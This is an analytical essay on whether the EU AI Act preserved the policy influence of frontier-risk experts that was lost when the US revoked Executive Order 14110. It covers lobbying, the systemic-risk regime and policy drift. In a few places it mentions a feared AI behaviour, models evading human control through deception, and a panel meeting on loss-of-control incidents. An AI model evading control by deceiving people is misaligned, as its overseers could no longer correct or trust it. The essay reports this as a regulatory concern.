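# Did EU law preserve the influence of frontier-risk experts that was lost in the United States?

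## What is being compared, and how expert influence can be measured

Frontier-risk experts are researchers and advocates who focus on severe harms from the most capable AI models, such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. Their concerns entered US and EU policy in 2023. In October, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, and in December EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act. Biden's successor, Donald Trump, revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Act is still law, although the EU amended it in July 2026.

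Frontier-risk experts seem to have kept the influence in the EU that they lost in the United States, but the survival of a legal text is weaker evidence of this than it appears. A rule can remain law long after officials have stopped enforcing it or asking experts what it should mean.

### The two policies and the people around them

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, without national parliaments having to pass their own versions. A US executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Congress does not vote on it, and a later president can withdraw it with a signature. The regulation is therefore more legally entrenched, meaning that it is harder for later governments to undo.

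Biden's order obliged AI developers to share safety results with the government. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, treats this as a rather limited kind of transparency, since the public sees nothing. The AI Act regulates by category. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, such as one that runs a chatbot like ChatGPT, is one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The Act classes some GPAI models as having "systemic risk". According to Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, a model enters this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if its training used enough computation. Providers of these models have extra duties, which, together with the powers to enforce them, make up the systemic-risk regime.

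The Act leaves the practical meaning of the duties largely open. As Carey points out, it leaves technical standards, compliance methods and much of the risk assessment to industry and expert bodies. This delegated implementation creates several of the institutions that matter most to the experts. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises GPAI models. Providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply. A Scientific Panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and can formally alert it to systemic risks.

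The United States set up an AI Safety Institute inside its standards agency, NIST. The Trump administration later changed the institute's focus and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the spring of 2023, Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur and government adviser, helped design Britain's Frontier AI Task Force, which according to TIME became the first AI safety institute. Outside government, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety campaign on extreme risks, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the models at issue.

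### How experts come to matter

Political scientists use the term epistemic community for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about a problem and advise governments on it. The standard account comes from Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expertise and international policy. By Haas's definition, members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem and therefore which policies would help, and tests of what counts as good knowledge. They also pursue a common policy project, presumably because they think it will make people better off.

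Haas argues that experts gain influence when officials are uncertain. After a shock, officials may not know how a problem will develop, or even which policy would serve their own interests. They turn to specialists, who explain cause and effect, rule out some options and propose others. If the specialists then obtain posts in agencies and advisory bodies, their influence can outlast the crisis. Haas also allows that officials may consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, and to have someone to share the blame if it goes wrong.

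Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, reviewed later research on when epistemic communities succeed. They do better when the issue is uncertain and politically salient, when they have access to the top decision-makers, and when they either arrive early enough to shape the terms of the debate or work in a technical phase of policy that politicians mostly leave alone. It also helps if their rivals are less cohesive, if they have respected quantitative data, and if their aims fit the norms of existing institutions. Cross adds her own hypothesis that internal cohesion makes a community more persuasive.

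It is unclear how much cohesion experts need to influence policy. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American arms control community, which had a large influence on nuclear policy, was several factions with common ground against shared opponents. Frontier-risk experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, but they could probably be influential with a similarly loose alliance. Their weakness in 2023 was their quantitative evidence. Carey calls the systemic risks of GPAI models speculative and diffuse, in contrast to financial crises, which economists have documented at length.

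Some of the conditions on Cross's list weaken over time. In *Activism by the AI Community*, written well before the events at issue here, Belfield (2020) applied the list to AI researchers and expected most of the conditions to last, including the researchers' access to decision-makers, their high status and evidence within their expertise. But Belfield also expected AI to become less novel and the terms of debate more fixed, and thought the subject might become more politicised. Belfield thought the window of influence might be shrinking but was unlikely to close. Leicht, writing closer to the events in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, similarly argues that politicians in 2023 badly wanted someone to explain AI to them and would put up with the policy advice that came with the explanation, whereas they now know more and think they know more than they do.

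So some loss of influence after 2024 would be unremarkable under any legal form. Experts can also lose influence because they have succeeded. Cross retells how experts on trade in services persuaded governments to bring services into world trade talks, then mattered less because governments had taken up the idea. Fewer meetings between experts and officials could mean that officials have lost interest or that they have already adopted the experts' ideas. We can distinguish the two only by looking at what happens to the policy afterwards.

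### Why influence is hard to attribute

Haas offers a test to separate an epistemic community from an interest group. An epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined its beliefs about cause and effect, whereas an interest group would carry on. The test is good in principle but nearly useless for frontier risk, where research and campaigning overlap. A 2026 essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, argues that AI governance work should be judged "by minds moved, not by clever papers", and its author discloses running a think tank that does this sort of persuasion. This overlap does not make the underlying beliefs wrong, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a government was responding to knowledge or to lobbying.

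Some companies asked for the same things as the experts, which makes expert influence harder to measure. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *The Year of Governance*, an online timeline, lists the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among its signatories, alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Two weeks earlier Altman had asked the US Senate for federal licensing of frontier models, which critics saw as an attempt to keep competitors out.

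Deepak P. goes further, arguing that governments and corporations drove the enthusiasm for AI safety with little involvement from university researchers, and that the bosses of large technology firms may like the agenda because it doesn't threaten their dominance. The academics who signed the statement are some evidence against the first claim, but the second is harder to dismiss. If a professor and a chief executive both ask for the same rule and the government adopts it, the adoption doesn't show which of them the government listened to.

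It is also hard to tell why policy moves away from experts' advice, which can happen even if no one has refuted them. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone compares the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023 with the Paris AI Action Summit of early 2025, nominally part of the same series. She lists new governments, other priorities and a stronger sense of competition as possible reasons for the change of focus. Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, adds industry pressure, AI's record of success and the Trump administration's influence on other democracies.

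Haas's remedy is slow because the researcher has to identify the community's members and their beliefs, trace what they did, and look for credible outcomes that their advice prevented. The researcher has to examine rival explanations just as closely. Haas also recommends comparing countries where the community was active with those where it was not, and periods before, during and after its activity. Only part of this is possible for the EU and the United States, because the experts were active in both, and the two differ in many ways besides the legal form of their AI policy.

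### Five measures

Influence itself is invisible, so the practical course is to watch five things that it ought to change, with a concrete indicator for each.

1. Rules in force are the duties that legally bind developers of the most capable models on a given date. The indicator is a count of those duties.
2. What the rules demand is their strictness. A duty to test a model could mean an afternoon's work for an in-house team or several weeks for outsiders. The indicator is whether a developer must let independent evaluators test a model before release.
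3. Capacity and enforcement are the means and the willingness to make developers comply. The indicator is the number of supervisory staff, set against the number of models they supervise.
4. Experts' access to decisions is their chance to be in the room while officials can still change course. The indicator is the number of independent experts on bodies that advise the regulator.
5. Changes in what developers do are the actual effect. The indicator is the number of releases that developers delay or alter because of a rule.

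The EU seems to give frontier-risk experts strong access to officials. The European Commission lists 60 members of the Scientific Panel, including Bengio, who serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms. On 9 October 2026 the Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, and on recursive self-improvement (AI systems that help to build better AI systems). Both topics are very close to the core concerns of frontier-risk experts. But seats and meetings show only that officials hear the experts. Measuring influence also requires knowing how often the Panel's warnings lead the AI Office to act.

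Developers can comply with the Act without changing what they do, for example by filing papers they would have written anyway. Carey notes that many companies already met many of the Act's documentation requirements.

### How a rule can survive and stop working

Policy drift is the weakening of a policy whose text stays the same while circumstances change or enforcement lags. Hacker (2004) developed the idea in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* to explain why American social programmes looked stable on paper while families bore more and more risk. One of Hacker's cases is ERISA, a 1974 law on workplace benefits. A little-noticed clause exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. Employers rushed to set up such plans, which pooled less of the risk of illness across firms, and the exemption then hindered states that tried to widen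 coverage. To keep this outcome, employers only had to stop Congress from amending the clause.

Drift can happen without an opponent, though. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) includes among its examples regulatory agencies whose number of inspectors fails to keep up with the activity they inspect. To see how this would look for AI, suppose a law requires developers of highly capable models to send a regulator a risk assessment before each release. In the first year, five developers release two models each, and a staff of 20 can put two people on every assessment. Three years later, ten developers release six models each, but the staff is still 20, so each person has three assessments to read. The staff begin to check only that the forms are complete, and they stop calling the outside experts who used to help. Developers cut their testing short when they notice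 this.

In this example, the law and its formal requirements have not changed, but staff time per assessment has fallen to a sixth of its earlier level, experts have lost their access, and developers take less care. Counting only statutes would miss this decline.

Hacker distinguishes drift from conversion, in which officials turn an existing policy to new purposes, and from revision, in which lawmakers rewrite or repeal it. Trump's revocation of the order and the EU's amendment of July 2026 were both revisions. In Hacker's scheme, drift is most likely where a policy is hard to amend and leaves officials little discretion, while wide discretion makes conversion easier. The AI Act leaves so much to the AI Office and to codes that, by that reasoning, it is at least as open to conversion through lenient interpretation as to drift through neglect. Galvin and Hacker concede that drift and conversion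 often overlap, and the result for the experts is much the same, because in both cases the text stays in place while its effect shrinks.

The Act contains some protection against drift, because the Commission can change the computation threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law. Galvin and Hacker find drift less likely where rules update automatically, as with benefits that rise with inflation. The threshold gives less protection than such rules because the Commission has to decide to change it.

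### Three hypotheses

One possibility is that the EU is on a different path because its law protected the experts' gains from a reversal like the American one. A second is slower decline, in which competition, industry pressure and fading novelty reduce experts' influence in both places and EU regulation only delays the loss. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* took a similar view before Trump revoked the order, when it surveyed frontier-risk rules from California to Europe and found failures and "precarious achievements". A third possibility is policy drift, in which the rules stay in force but lose their effect.

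| Measure | Different path | Slower decline | Survival with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in force | Duties stay and take effect on schedule | Lawmakers repeal or postpone duties, later than in the US | Duties stay |
| What the rules demand | Demands hold or tighten | Amendments soften them | The wording holds but fits newer models less well |
| Capacity and enforcement | Staff grow with the number of models, and the AI Office uses its powers | Governments cut staff or powers | Staff lag behind the models, and the AI Office opens few cases |
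| Experts' access | Officials consult experts and act on the advice | Experts lose their seats | Experts keep their seats, but officials rarely act on the advice |
| What developers do | Developers test more, or delay releases, because of the rules | Developers drop practices as the duties go | Developers file the papers and change little else |

Researchers cannot distinguish a different path from survival with drift by reading the law alone. They also need evidence on staff numbers, enforcement cases and developers' conduct. Slower decline and drift can occur together. If lawmakers amend the law to postpone one duty while the regulator neglects another, the amendment is evidence for slower decline and the neglect is evidence for drift.

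The slower-decline explanation also depends on what happens in the United States, because it assumes that the EU is following it in the same decline. If frontier-risk experts regained influence in the United States on these same measures, that assumption would be doubtful, and it would be more accurate to say that their influence rises and falls with governments and events. A US recovery would not show that the EU is on the different path, however, since experts could still be losing influence in Brussels for European reasons.

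## 2021 to 2023: how frontier-risk concerns entered EU law and US executive policy

The European Commission drafts EU laws. The Council, where national governments sit, and the elected Parliament each propose changes, and negotiators from all three then agree on a final text in closed meetings called trilogues. For the AI Act, this process took from April 2021 to December 2023. The Commission's draft had no rules for GPAI, so everything frontier-risk experts later counted as a gain was added by amendment. The dates of those amendments are some of the best evidence about who caused them.

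### The proposal of April 2021

The Commission's proposal regulated uses of AI. It banned a few, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones in fields such as employment and law enforcement, and left most others alone. It classified systems by their intended purpose. This works for a program that only looks for skin cancer in photographs or only finds potholes. But one system may do both and much else, as the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) pointed out, and such a system has no single purpose to classify. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared later attempts to fit such systems into the Act to forcing a square peg into a round hole.

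Frontier-risk experts had little standing in Brussels at this point. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the Commission's expert group on AI, had proposed red lines for artificial general intelligence and for AI that people can no longer understand and control. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, nobody took him seriously.

The first formal requests from frontier-risk experts, in August 2021, were mild. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had just opened a Brussels office, published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) on 4 August. A week later, researchers at Cambridge and Valencia, including Belfield and Whittlestone, sent in their *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021). They broadly supported the proposal but saw a gap in it. If a firm adapted a general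 language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 for medical decisions, it was unclear whether the firm or OpenAI would have to meet the high-risk requirements. They urged the Commission to resolve this before such systems dominated the market. They also wanted the Commission to be able to add new high-risk areas to the law and to count harms to society as well as to individuals.

### The Council's position of December 2022

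The Council acted first, when Slovenia, which held its rotating six-month presidency in late 2021, added an article on "general purpose AI systems" to the draft. Some people who worried about the far future were pleased. In *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor called the new section the most important change for "longtermists". Another replied that, given the definition, it would be no more relevant to controlling human-level AI than the rest of the law.

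In Brussels, critics complained that the article was too weak. Shrishak and Uuk (2022) argued in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* that it did not address the harms from these systems. Uuk worked for FLI, while Shrishak worked for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which is not a frontier-risk group.

By May 2022, when France held the presidency and was redrafting the article, FLI had a detailed counter-proposal. Developers would have to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and its other high-risk requirements as far as possible. They would also have to assess foreseeable misuse and keep checking for new risks. Before release, an accredited outside body would have to examine their quality management and technical documentation. The paper doesn't mention extinction, weapons or loss of control. FLI's main argument was fairness to small companies.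 It said that if the law placed no duties on developers, the whole burden would fall on European start-ups that built on their models, and these start-ups might be unable to comply because they had not made the models.

This argument won allies that talk of extinction probably would not have. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) records that ten civil society organisations, including the digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now, backed duties on developers in October 2022. Mozilla (2022) made much the same point about small firms in a brief. FLI also says that Axel Voss, a conservative German member of the European Parliament, put a version of its proposed definition into a committee draft. Voss's adviser Kai Zenner called the group "rather pragmatic" and praised its legal and technical expertise, though he thought it sometimes worried too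 much about technology. NEWS.am reported the remark in a paraphrase of a Politico article, which credited FLI's three-person Brussels team with influence over some of the Act's most controversial elements and put Google and Microsoft on the losing side.

Industry wanted the law to exclude developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI). *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, argued that including GPAI undermined the risk-based approach and that companies along the supply chain should simply cooperate. Shortly before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI argued to EU officials that the law should regulate applications rather than the technology itself.

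The Council adopted a compromise position on 6 December 2022. According to SCL's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, some of the high-risk requirements would apply to GPAI, but only after the Commission had consulted, assessed the impact and passed an implementing act (secondary legislation) specifying how. The text also let developers check their own compliance, and it exempted those who excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had reason to expect misuse. Bitkom also disliked the delay, because it thought such a central question should be settled in the law itself. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* attributed the delay to lobbying by American technology companies.

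EU governments had agreed to cover GPAI in the Act before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the vote. The text that ministers adopted was already in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), dated 25 November. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decision-making, quotes the definition of a general purpose AI system from that document.

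### Parliament's position of June 2023

Parliament had been discussing general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, but ChatGPT made the debate urgent. In March 2023 the two MEPs leading the work, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, another MEP, objected that this would make many harmless activities high-risk. In an open letter the same month, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

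People with little sympathy for that letter also demanded strict rules. The Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, who wanted the EU to regulate GPAI models as high-risk. Mark Surman of Mozilla also wanted the Act to cover these models, while warning against being distracted by hype.

Parliament's text of June 2023 dropped the idea of treating all GPAI as high-risk. It created a category of "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks, and wrote duties for them directly into the law. Developers would have to show that they had dealt with reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted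 material used in training. Sarah Chander of EDRi thought this was much narrower than the earlier drafts.

FLI supported the new duties but asked for more. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) again called for outside assessment before release. They also wanted developers to run "know your customer" checks, as banks do, and to tell a new AI Office about planned releases. They wanted the duties in the law itself because implementing acts would take too long. FLI's reasons had changed since May 2022, and it now argued openly as a frontier-risk organisation. Alongside concerns about bias and small firms, Brakel and Uuk warned that AI could make it cheap to develop chemical, biological and cyber weapons, and they wanted the law to cover systems that plan and act.

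The companies lobbied over the details. Microsoft asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts from the duties on foundation models. Google wanted rules only for the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses. Meta sent governments a 134-page table in the negotiators' own format, with a column for its preferred wording. In August, two months before issuing its own order on AI safety, the Biden administration also circulated suggested edits. One would have loosened outside checks on foundation models by saying that the experts who carry them out "need only be 'sufficiently' independent".

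### What the lobbying figures show

The best figures come from Corporate Europe Observatory, which counted 277 meetings on AI that MEPs registered in 2023, up to mid-October. Industry and trade associations accounted for 185 and civil society for about one in ten. In March alone there were 67 meetings, including seven with the American Chamber of Commerce and four each with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Technology companies' declared spending on EU lobbying of all kinds rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million.

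The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its staff sorted the meetings into categories, though they worked from public registers. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* repeats the shares but does not independently confirm them, because Bram Vranken, who wrote it, works for the Observatory. The figures are probably about right as a measure of access. They are a much weaker measure of what the lobbying achieved, since companies naturally ask for more meetings when a legislator proposes to regulate them.

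There is no comparable figure for the experts' spending, because since September 2021 organisations that register as non-commercial have not had to declare a lobbying budget in the EU register. For example, LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) lists the equivalent of two full-time lobbyists and seven high-level meetings with the Commission for that nonprofit, which works on AI governance, but no costs. FLI had a small Brussels team but drew on large donors, including Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Still, the companies had far more people and meetings, and the Act would have no GPAI rules if access alone had decided the outcome.

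### November 2023: three governments object

By October 2023 negotiators were considering a separate top tier for "very capable foundation models", whose abilities went beyond the state of the art and which people might not yet fully understand. Developers in this tier would face regular external vetting, and The Future Society estimated that about ten would qualify. This was the first version of the text to base who had to comply on the central worry of frontier-risk experts, that AI capabilities might advance faster than people's understanding of them.

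The companies disagreed about a tier based on capability. Microsoft argued on 13 October that the Act should cover only the most capable models, several days before the press reported the idea. Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier. In July, FLI had asked for the same duties for all GPAI and had opposed separate rules for foundation models because developers might change their business models to avoid them. A capability tier differs from the separate rules FLI opposed, but it still exempted most developers from duties that FLI wanted them to have.

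The talks broke down on 10 November, when France, Germany and Italy refused binding rules for foundation models and Parliament's negotiators walked out. The three governments then proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper. In a strongly critical essay, *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, Bareis (2023) asked how a rule could be mandatory if nobody enforced it. He blamed pressure from two start-ups, France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha.

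There is a fair amount of evidence in Mistral's case. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and a founding adviser to the company, ran its EU relations and helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate costs. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), President Emmanuel Macron lobbied openly for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral. But ministers could also have wanted a national AI industry without being lobbied. Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, said that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe.

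On 28 November AI experts responded with a public letter telling the German government that dropping foundation models from the EU AI Act would be seen as a "historic failure". ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, ran a media campaign against the exemption in November and December. Its *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* lists having "defeated" the exemption among the group's achievements.

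The dates make that claim hard to accept as it stands. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note from the Spanish presidency to the other governments, is dated 28 November, the same day as the experts' letter. It already contained a compromise with extra duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The letter cannot have caused a draft that officials circulated the same day. Public pressure may have helped the draft survive the following ten days, but ControlAI offers no evidence connecting its campaign to any negotiator's decision. A simpler explanation is that the governments risked losing the whole Act, because Parliament had shown that it would walk out and European elections were due in June 2024.

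### The December deal

The Spanish draft had two tiers. Every GPAI developer would have to evaluate its models, keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The draft presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A second trigger was 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The codes of practice for showing compliance did not exist yet.

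The presidency told governments that this involved "only very limited obligations". It had reason to make the duties sound small because it was trying to win over reluctant governments, but a comparison with FLI's requests of July 2023 suggests that the description was roughly accurate.

| What FLI asked for | The draft of 28 November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Duties in the law itself | In the law, with codes of practice to supply the detail |
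| Assessment by an accredited outside body before release | Not required |
| "Know your customer" checks | Not required |
| No exemption for developers who rule out high-risk uses | Duties apply to the model whatever its use |
| An independent AI agency | An AI Office inside the Commission |

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after 36 hours of talks, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). The deal kept the two tiers and the codes but did not restore outside assessment before release. It cut the computation threshold to 10^25, a tenth of the Spanish figure, which brought more models into the upper tier. So the last round of talks made the rules stricter in at least one respect, despite the three governments' objections.

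### The American route

In the United States, similar concerns went from an open letter to a presidential order in about seven months, and Congress never voted on them. Altman appeared before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, and in July the same subcommittee heard from Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei warned that AI might soon help people build biological weapons. The senators therefore heard the case for frontier risk both from academics and from a company that would have to follow the rules.

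A few days before that hearing, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House, with no penalty for breaking them. They promised to conduct internal and external security testing before release and to share information about risks with governments and each other.

The order of 30 October made part of this, the sharing of safety results, mandatory. In December, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had played a key role in drafting the order. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the work on frontier risk. This is more direct evidence of expert influence on a text than anything in the EU record. It doesn't show that RAND persuaded the White House of anything, because officials who were already worried may have gone to RAND for help,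 as Haas's account would predict.

The order needed the agreement of only one administration, but Congress was harder to convince. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a later Politico article excerpted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Representative Ted Lieu said he could not legislate on fear of frontier models alone and needed to know the specific harm. Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House task force on AI, called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path" after months of conversations with IBM and its allies.

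The two processes also affected each other. The Spanish draft used the same threshold of 10^26 operations that Biden's order had set four weeks earlier, which was probably not a coincidence. Bareis cited the order as a sign that even the United States had given up its hands-off approach. The order therefore helped the case for binding rules in Brussels, although the Biden administration had lobbied there for weaker rules.

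### What would have happened without the experts

The EU would probably have adopted some rules for GPAI even without concerns about frontier risk. MEPs could hardly pass an AI law that ignored ChatGPT, the best-known AI product in the world. Gstrein and colleagues, citing Zenner, say Parliament also wanted to assign responsibility along the whole supply chain, so that developers would catch problems such as language bias before other firms built on their models. Copyright holders, digital rights groups and critics of large technology companies all wanted something from the developers too. Documentation duties and a summary of training data would satisfy most of them.

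The supposed demands of downstream firms are weaker evidence than they look. Many of the advocates for small European companies were nonprofits such as FLI and Mozilla, and the companies that organised mostly took the other side. Bitkom opposed the inclusion of GPAI, and an Airbus chairman helped to launch the letter from the 150 firms. Some small firms may well have wanted protection from their suppliers, but few seem to have lobbied for it.

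GPAI was in the Council's text before ChatGPT existed, so ChatGPT cannot explain why it was included. The Cambridge researchers had raised the problem in August 2021, and Slovenia's article appeared within months. This timing is consistent with expert influence but doesn't prove it, because other groups had noticed the same gap in the draft. ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI, published its own criticism early in 2022, and FLI drew heavily on it.

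The systemic-risk tier is harder to explain without frontier-risk experts. Neither the Council's 2022 position nor Parliament's 2023 position set apart the most capable models. Concerns about bias or copyright give no reason to set them apart, because a small model can discriminate or copy just as well as a large one. The November draft defined systemic risk in terms of the most advanced capabilities and listed national security and public health among the things at stake, which is close to how frontier-risk experts describe the problem. But the tier was also a convenient compromise, because it let governments protect start-ups like Mistral from the heavier duties while Parliament kept binding rules for the large American companies. The experts probably supplied the idea, and the negotiators put it into the law because it helped them reach agreement.

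### A win or a defeat?

Shortly before the deal, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that technology companies had largely succeeded in preventing the requirements it thought foundation models needed. In its account, the debate had moved from self-regulation to proposals for outside control and back to self-assessment. It added that talk of existential risk had helped the companies by getting them meetings with political leaders and drawing attention away from harms that AI was already causing. If this is right, the experts' success in setting the agenda partly worked against strict regulation.

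Deepak P. makes a related claim, that enthusiasm for AI safety pushed the Act away from protecting people and towards making AI itself "safe". His evidence is thin, because he compares the 2021 draft with a single sentence in a December 2023 Parliament press release, and that sentence also promises respect for fundamental rights.

In April 2021 the draft Act had no rules for GPAI, and in November 2023 three of the largest member states wanted to leave foundation models to codes of conduct. A month later the Act had binding duties, a special regime for the most capable models and a regulator to supervise it. ControlAI had reason to celebrate this change, even if it exaggerates its own part. Compared with FLI's requests, the experts got most of what they wanted on which developers the law should cover, but rather little of what they wanted those developers to do.

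The deal was therefore a clear gain, at least on paper, on the first of the five measures, rules in force. Gains and losses were closer to balanced on the second, what the rules demand, because negotiators gave up the outside assessment that FLI had sought since May 2022 and left much of the rest to codes that nobody had written yet. Drafting such codes tends to favour organisations with the resources to take part. A participant in technical standard-setting told the Observatory that the work takes hours every week, that most nonprofits lack the time and money for it, and that large companies have whole teams for it.

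## 2024: what each side had locked in, and how it could be undone

The December 2023 deal took another seven months to become law. European Sources Online records that Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the EU published it on 12 July. The official record of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists its end of validity as 31 December 9999, a placeholder meaning that the law has no expiry date. Biden's order had no expiry date either, but its survival depended on who won the presidential election that November.

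### Which models the Act covers

Under Article 51, a GPAI model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact (European Commission, *Article 51*). According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), only a handful of companies were developing such models at the time.

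Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that its model will cross it. According to Recital 112, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, developers plan training and allocate computing power well in advance, so they can often give notice before training ends. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission can reject the argument. If the Commission has designated a model by decision, the developer can ask it to reconsider after six months.

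The Commission makes these designations using the criteria in Annex XIII. They include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size and quality of the training data, the amount of computation used, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and the number of users. Having 10,000 registered business users, which triggered the duties in the Spanish draft, is now a reason to presume that a model has a large effect on the market.

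Designation matters because computation is only a rough guide to capability. Without designation, a developer that found a way to train a dangerous model with less computation would escape the extra duties. But while the presumption applies automatically, officials have to build a case for each designation and may have to defend it in court.

### What developers have to do

Article 55 keeps the Spanish draft's extra duties on systemic risks, serious incidents and security. The security duty covers the hardware as well as the model. Developers must also evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.

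The Act does not set a limit on acceptable risk, and developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model. The recitals mention internal or independent external testing "as appropriate", which leaves open the choice between the two. The 2024 text therefore scores a no on the indicator for what the rules require, which is compulsory independent testing before release.

Article 56 leaves the detail to codes of practice. The AI Office may invite developers to help draw them up, and civil society, academics and independent experts may support the work, but the drafters don't have to follow the experts' advice. Developers can rely on a code to show compliance until formal European standards exist, and a developer that doesn't follow one has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. To guard against stalling, the Act allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate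 code was ready by August 2025.

### Who can raise the alarm and who can act on it

Article 68 creates the Scientific Panel, whose members must be independent of AI developers. The Commission chooses them for their expertise and decides how many there are. Under Article 90, the Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class but hasn't been put there. The alert must give facts and reasons. The Commission may then use its powers but doesn't have to.

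Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information, including on the Panel's behalf. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. This is the closest the Act comes to the outside assessment the Future of Life Institute wanted, but it happens only if the AI Office chooses. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

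Article 101 caps the fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum would be €15 million, or 30% of its turnover.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold, and a member of the Panel finds it unusually helpful for designing a pathogen. The Panel sends an alert to the AI Office, which asks the developer for its test results, finds them inadequate, and has outside biologists test the model. The Commission then designates it as a systemic-risk model and orders the developer to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The Act permits all of these steps but doesn't require the Commission to take any of them.

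The timetable also delayed the law's effect. The duties on GPAI developers, including those in Article 55, would apply from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine developers for breaching them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers had until August 2027 to comply.

### What the executive order required

The order described the danger in terms much closer to the experts' own. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health (Federal Register, 2023). Its three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards on the finished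 product did not exempt a model, so a developer couldn't avoid the rules by training its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests.

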